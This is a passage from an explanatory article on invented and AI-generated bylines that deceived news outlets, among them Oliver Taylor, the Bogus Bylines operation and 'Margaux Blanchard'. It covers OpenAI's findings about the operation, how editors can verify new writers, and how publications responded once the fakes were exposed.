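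OpenAI thought the activity in that record looked like the work of a commercial contractor running a campaign for a client, but it could not identify the contractor. The evidence supports an origin in Iran but doesn't show that the Iranian government ordered the articles. Nobody established even that much about Taylor. OpenAI published its findings more than fourteen months after the earliest article. A model provider can monitor only its own customers, so OpenAI would have had nothing to examine if the operator had run a downloadable model on a private computer.

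OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spreads beyond the accounts that launched it. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the articles were in Category 4 and the operation's social media comments in Category 2. OpenAI had earlier described Category 2 as activity on several platforms without evidence that real people took up the content or shared it widely. Most operations the company tracks score 1 or 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

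The articles scored higher because established outlets published them, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers. The rating measures access and doesn't show that the articles changed anybody's mind. They often drew few comments or reactions, as Taylor's had.

At least one of the portraits was synthetic. OpenAI's online verification tool identified Hoskins's author photograph as the product of OpenAI's software, according to *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian article with screenshots from The Washington Post. This result can't be extended to the other six writers.

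### The column in the Port St. Joe Star

The Port St. Joe Star ran the photograph in September 2026 with a column by Hoskins about the cost of the Iran war. The Star is a weekly paper in a Florida county of about 15,000 people. Its publisher, David Adlerstein, received the column from PeaceVoice, a small liberal think tank in Oregon that had sent the paper material for years.

Adlerstein told The Washington Post that he did not usually run PeaceVoice's columns because the area is very conservative. He liked this one because it was thoughtful and did not attack President Trump harshly. He saw no need to check where the column came from or who the author was, since he already knew PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice said it had been unaware of the deception. It tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions after OpenAI contacted it.

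Adlerstein chose the column with some care, but he was judging its argument and tone. It was reasonable for him to trust PeaceVoice, a real organisation he had dealt with for a long time, but that history was no evidence about a freelance writer whom PeaceVoice itself had failed to identify as a fake. Hoskins reached the Star with a familiar organisation's name attached, whereas Taylor's operator had to persuade each editor with a cold email.

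### Checks that still help in 2026

These checks can still separate real contributors from invented ones. They run roughly from the most informative to the least.

1. Ask for proof of identity, in confidence if the writer uses a pen name. Taylor failed this check. An operator can get round it with forged documents or a real person as a front. In the Russian operation that OpenAI exposed alongside Bogus Bylines, the Latin American staff of a sham think tank apparently did not know whom they worked for, and they could have proved their identities honestly.
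2. Confirm a claim with the institution concerned, using contact details that the editor finds independently. This caught Taylor and Navid Barani. It fails if the operator borrows a real graduate's name, and a biography that says only "freelance writer" leaves nobody to ask.
3. Speak to the writer, and to somebody who has worked with them. A dead number is a reason to hold an article until the writer supplies a better one. A well-funded operator can hire people to talk, as the targets of the 2018 and 2019 approaches found when polite strangers met them in hotels.
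4. Ask a supplier what it checked before it passed an article on. The answer is useful only if the supplier went beyond the biography and the writer's earlier articles.
5. Look at where and when the writer's social media accounts began and where they connect from. Hoskins's labels contradicted his biography. An operator based in the right country would avoid the problem, and a genuine American reporting from the Middle East might set off a false alarm.
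6. Compare the writer with other contributors, including their websites, phrasing and photographs, and search for each portrait both as supplied and flipped. Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles under four of the seven Bogus Bylines names, so it had material to compare. Separate accounts and websites for each persona make this harder, and a lone persona defeats it.
7. Run the portrait through the verification tools that AI companies provide. A match is informative, as it was for Hoskins, but a stolen photograph or a face from another company's generator will pass.
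8. Search for a past that other people recorded. An empty result justifies the checks above, though it will also pick out newcomers and private people. A patient operator can fill the results with articles and profiles, so a full page of them should not end the inquiry.

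## What editors did before and after the exposure

Editors could have made most of these checks in 2020, but those at The Jerusalem Post and The Algemeiner told Satter that they accepted Taylor's cold, unpaid pitches without taking aggressive steps to establish who he was. "We're not a counterintelligence operation," said Dovid Efune, The Algemeiner's editor-in-chief, but he added that the paper had since introduced new safeguards, which Satter's report doesn't detail.

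Efune has a point about resources, since an opinion desk can't investigate everyone who writes in. But the most informative check on Taylor was to ask his university one question. Even without knowing who Taylor was, an editor could see that his article accused two named people of sympathy with terrorists, a charge that needs evidence whoever makes it.

War on Want complained that The Algemeiner and Arutz Sheva had verified neither Taylor's identity nor his claims. The charity overstates the Reuters report by presenting this as its finding. Satter's report covers the vetting of Taylor's identity at The Algemeiner and The Jerusalem Post, and doesn't discuss whether anyone checked his claims.

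### How the four outlets responded

| Outlet | What it did with Taylor's work | How its editor responded |
|---|---|---|
| The Algemeiner | Deleted it after Reuters began asking about him | Efune ignored Taylor's emails of protest |
| The Times of Israel | Deleted it after Reuters began asking about him | Miriam Herschlag, the opinion editor, rebuffed Taylor's protest when he failed to prove his identity |
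| The Jerusalem Post | Kept its article at first, then removed it after Reuters published its story | Yaakov Katz, the editor-in-chief, did not answer when Reuters asked whether the article would stay up |
| Arutz Sheva | Cut the "terrorist sympathizers" reference after a complaint from the couple, but kept the articles | Yoni Kempinski said that outlets often use pseudonyms for opinion articles |

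Two versions of Satter's report are in circulation. The Jerusalem Post's article was still online according to the early version, but had been removed by the time of the later one.

JTA says that some outlets left Taylor's pieces up with editor's notes, but it doesn't name the outlets or quote a note. Arutz Sheva is the only one of the four that kept his work up permanently. Satter and War on Want both describe an edit there, but neither mentions a note. According to War on Want, Arutz Sheva made the edit, which removed one phrase, after the couple's lawyers got in touch. A reporter's questions led The Algemeiner to delete its whole article.

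The Times of Israel asked Taylor to prove his identity only after it had published and then deleted his work. If Herschlag had asked for the same proof when he first wrote, she would probably never have published him.

### The pseudonym defence

Kempinski told Satter that "in many cases" news outlets "use pseudonyms to byline opinion articles". That is true, and some writers need a pen name for their safety. But Kempinski would not say whether he considered Taylor a pseudonym. If he had known the real writer, he could have said so without naming them. Two other newspapers had already tried and failed to confirm that Taylor existed.

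An editor who knows the person behind a pen name can judge whether the writer understands the subject and whether they have an undisclosed interest in it. The editor can also tell readers that the name is not real, which readers of Taylor's articles were not told, and pass complaints to someone who has to answer them. An editor can't do any of this reliably if nobody at the outlet knows who the writer is.

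A reader can weigh the case for sanctions on Iran without knowing who is making it. But when a writer calls Masri and Barnard "known terrorist sympathizers," readers have to trust what the writer knows about them. The couple could not find out what Taylor had relied on or why he had picked them. Because the writer could not be identified, only the outlet could answer for the charge, so it needed its own evidence.

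A writer can also easily explain a mismatched byline by claiming to use a pen name. *Who’s Sending AI Scam Story Pitches to Newsrooms?* (Krichel, 2026) describes three almost identical pitches that reached editors at The Tyee, a Canadian news site, within three minutes. When The Tyee asked two of the senders for a portfolio, both linked to the same website, where the articles had somebody else's byline. When asked about this, the emailer said he sometimes used a pen name. In a later video call, he said he lived in Nigeria and did not plan to speak to any sources.

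### Delete, explain, keep or adopt

Editors had faced the same decision a week earlier, when The Daily Beast exposed a network of 19 personas. Newsmax, The Post Millennial, The National Interest and The Jerusalem Post deleted the network's articles without a statement. Newsmax also removed the page that listed "Raphael Badani" as one of its "insiders".

Silently deleting an article keeps new readers from finding it, which is probably what a person accused in it wants first. But people who have already read it never learn that anything was wrong, and the accused person has nothing to show an employer or a bank that has seen a copy. An editor who later searches for the writer's name also finds no warning.

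The Washington Examiner left a note saying that it had removed its article "after an investigation into its provenance and authorship". Readers could tell that there was a problem with the author, but not that the author was invented. In September 2019 International Policy Digest took down one of the network's articles with a note that misplaced the problem, attributing the removal to "criticism of the article's sourcing". By November it was publishing another persona from the same network, "Michel Haddad", and it later ran work from Bogus Bylines.

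Spiked, a British libertarian site, put notes above its two articles and kept the text for "transparency". This is a reasonable choice for articles about Gulf politics, because readers can see what the propaganda looked like. It would have been a poor one for Taylor's article in The Algemeiner, because the accusation against the named couple would have stayed online, and a warning about the author would not have withdrawn it. Arutz Sheva instead cut the worst phrase but, as far as Satter and War on Want report, left readers to think that a student called Oliver Taylor had written the rest.

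Human Events, an American conservative site, defended its article. Its editors said they had found no factual errors, still agreed with the thesis and were "adopting its arguments as a publication". This makes some sense, because an argument isn't wrong just because an invented person made it, and readers now know who stands behind it. But they still don't know who wanted the article in Human Events or why. If The Algemeiner had done the same with Taylor's article, Masri and Barnard would have had a real opponent to answer, but the newspaper would have been making the accusation itself.

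When an article accuses named people, the best remedy is to replace the text with a note. In it, the outlet should give the headline and byline, say that it could not confirm that the author exists, and withdraw the accusation without repeating it.

### How much harm the articles did

Taylor's articles drew minimal engagement on social media, and Satter reports no consequence for the couple beyond the accusation. Engagement is a poor measure of harm to individuals, though, because one reader in the right position can cause it. PayPal dropped War on Want in 2018 after receiving similar allegations about the charity.

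Follower counts can also understate political reach. None of the Twitter accounts in the network The Daily Beast exposed had more than a few dozen followers. Yet Ryan Fournier, a co-founder of Students for Trump, recommended a Human Events article by "Joyce Toledano" to nearly a million followers. The French senator Nathalie Goulet praised another persona's article about Facebook. When The Daily Beast told her the persona was fake, she replied, "Easy to tell after but thanks I will be careful". Satter describes no comparable endorsement of Taylor.

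Herschlag nevertheless called Taylor's articles dangerous. She thought they could distort public debate and make editors like her less willing to take a chance on unknown writers. She wanted to keep impostors out without setting up "barriers that prevent new voices from being heard". There is little sign that Taylor distorted any debate, but Herschlag's worry about new writers looks much better founded now than it did in 2020, mainly because of people who use AI to sell articles.

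### "Margaux Blanchard" and the payment check

Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*, found at least six publications that had run work by "Margaux Blanchard", supposedly a freelance journalist. Most of the articles named and quoted people whom Tobitt's magazine, Press Gazette, could not trace. One of these articles, in Wired, was about couples who marry inside online games such as Minecraft.

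Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* gives Wired's own account. The pitch suited the magazine perfectly, and Blanchard answered editing notes "promptly and amicably". But after publication she could not give Wired enough information for its payments system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the article through two AI text detectors, and both rated it as likely human-written. Wired concluded that the story was an AI fabrication only after looking more closely at the details and exchanging more emails with Blanchard. It had not properly fact-checked the story or had a senior editor review it, though it should generally do both for first-time contributors.

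Editors who questioned Blanchard about her reporting found reasons to doubt it. She offered Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where death investigators supposedly trained with human remains. Furedi could not find the town. Blanchard claimed to have made public records requests, but ignored him when he asked to see them. An anonymous editor rejected another pitch as vague and made up an example of the kind of source it needed. Blanchard replied that she would interview that made-up person.

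Furedi thought she could have got away with an opinion article, because on-the-ground reporting requires real places and real people. This helps explain Taylor's success. A columnist doesn't have to interview anyone, so an editor has fewer people to call and must rely more on the writer.

The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, published an opinion column by an invented author on 7 April 2026. Its opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, explains in *We Unknowingly Published an AI Column by a Fake Author* that he grew suspicious when the name on the invoice didn't match the byline. He then found that the writer's social media links were dead and the portrait was AI-generated. An editor at a company on the writer's résumé had already realized the same writer was fake. Edwards reviewed other recent submissions, found many more AI-generated columns from fake authors, and pulled three he had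 planned to publish.

Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, notes that an irregular payment had exposed both this writer and Blanchard. Taylor wanted no payment, so he could not have been exposed this way. An editor who accepts free work should therefore ask a stranger for the details the accounts department would need to pay them.

Wired removed the article within weeks of publishing it in May 2025, saying at first only that it did not meet its "editorial standards". Blanchard was still pitching in August. One editor she approached, who gave his name only as Mike, had turned her down after she sent him two scholarly papers with her name pasted over the real authors' names. He said he might have believed her if he had seen her bylines in well-known publications. A more candid note in May could have warned the editors she pitched next.

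The Mississippi Free Press was much more open. Plagiarism Today's *Mississippi Publication Accidentally Publishes AI Article* (2026) praises it for acting quickly, but criticizes its explanation for not naming the article or the author and for not giving more specific steps. The last complaint is a little harsh, because Edwards promised staff training, tighter editing and more recruitment through local networks. Leaving out the author's name is more serious, because another editor may have had an email from the same writer.

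### Screening new writers in 2026

Payment does not always expose a fraud. Cutts (2026), in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, describes how someone posing as Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist, sold a story to the news section of Science and was paid. Williams is real, so a search for her earlier work would only have reassured an editor. The impostor also approached Nature, where two experienced editors exchanged several rounds of emails with "Williams" before becoming suspicious, even though one of them knew the real Williams personally.

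Science published the story on 19 June 2026 and replaced the text on 16 September with a statement that the author had impersonated a journalist. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* describes the story as accurate, although Cutts reports that two of its quotations came from other writers' articles. Unlike Science, Human Events had treated accuracy as a reason to keep its article.

The staff of Science and the people quoted in the story had dealt with the impostor only by email. Tom Zeller Jr., who runs the science magazine Undark and wrote the Columbia Journalism Review article, has good reason to insist on speaking with writers. Undark received an elaborate pitch about a Vietnam War recruitment scheme from a writer with no publishing record that its editors could find. She avoided a video meeting but eventually agreed to speak. She turned out to be a young woman in Pakistan, perhaps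 still a child, who did not know the material in her pitch. Undark also makes writers tick a box to accept its ban on AI-generated text, but this has made no difference.

A conversation tests whether writers understand what they have submitted. Taylor's operator might have passed, because whoever wrote his articles presumably knew the subject. Text detectors would have been even less relevant, because they look for AI prose and an invented author can submit articles that a person wrote.

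Two of the Canadian editors Krichel interviewed have stopped inviting pitches from the public. Jimmy Thomson of the National Observer nearly published an article he had commissioned from a stranger after an open call. The draft had unnamed sources and no news hook, and five detectors rated 80% of it as likely to be AI-generated. Nicholas Hune-Brown edits The Local, a Toronto magazine that had often found new contributors through open calls. He made his last one in September 2025. About a year earlier, the pitches had all been "recognizably human", but this time he accepted one from a "Victoria Goldiee", then discovered that an expert she cited had never heard of her.

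Hune-Brown calls the retreat to familiar writers "pretty tragic", because a strong pitch used to give a chance to people who had not attended a prestigious journalism school. Brendan Maher, Nature's features editor, told Zeller that he now has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him. These are the experiences of a few editors, and nobody has measured how many newcomers have lost work. In a February 2026 article cited by Krichel, Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute drew on responses from 45 freelancers and editors and found no clear pattern in how AI was affecting freelance work. But she expected that warier editors could make it harder for young journalists to start.

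Thomson is now more sceptical of writers whom no colleague has recommended, and Hune-Brown meets young writers for coffee before they pitch. Both methods favour people who already live near an editor or know one. Asking for earlier bylines also works against beginners, who have none, and bylines don't prove that a writer is real, since Blanchard and the Bogus Bylines personas had plenty. Thomson would like a journalists' association to run a portal where writers could verify themselves once and then pitch to many editors. That could help unknown writers if the association did not require a list of publications as proof.

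The Local now also asks all its freelancers for annotated drafts, which a beginner with sound evidence can supply as well as a veteran can. This requirement would have been a good test of Taylor's article too, because even a real student at Birmingham would have had to show evidence for the phrase "known terrorist sympathizers".
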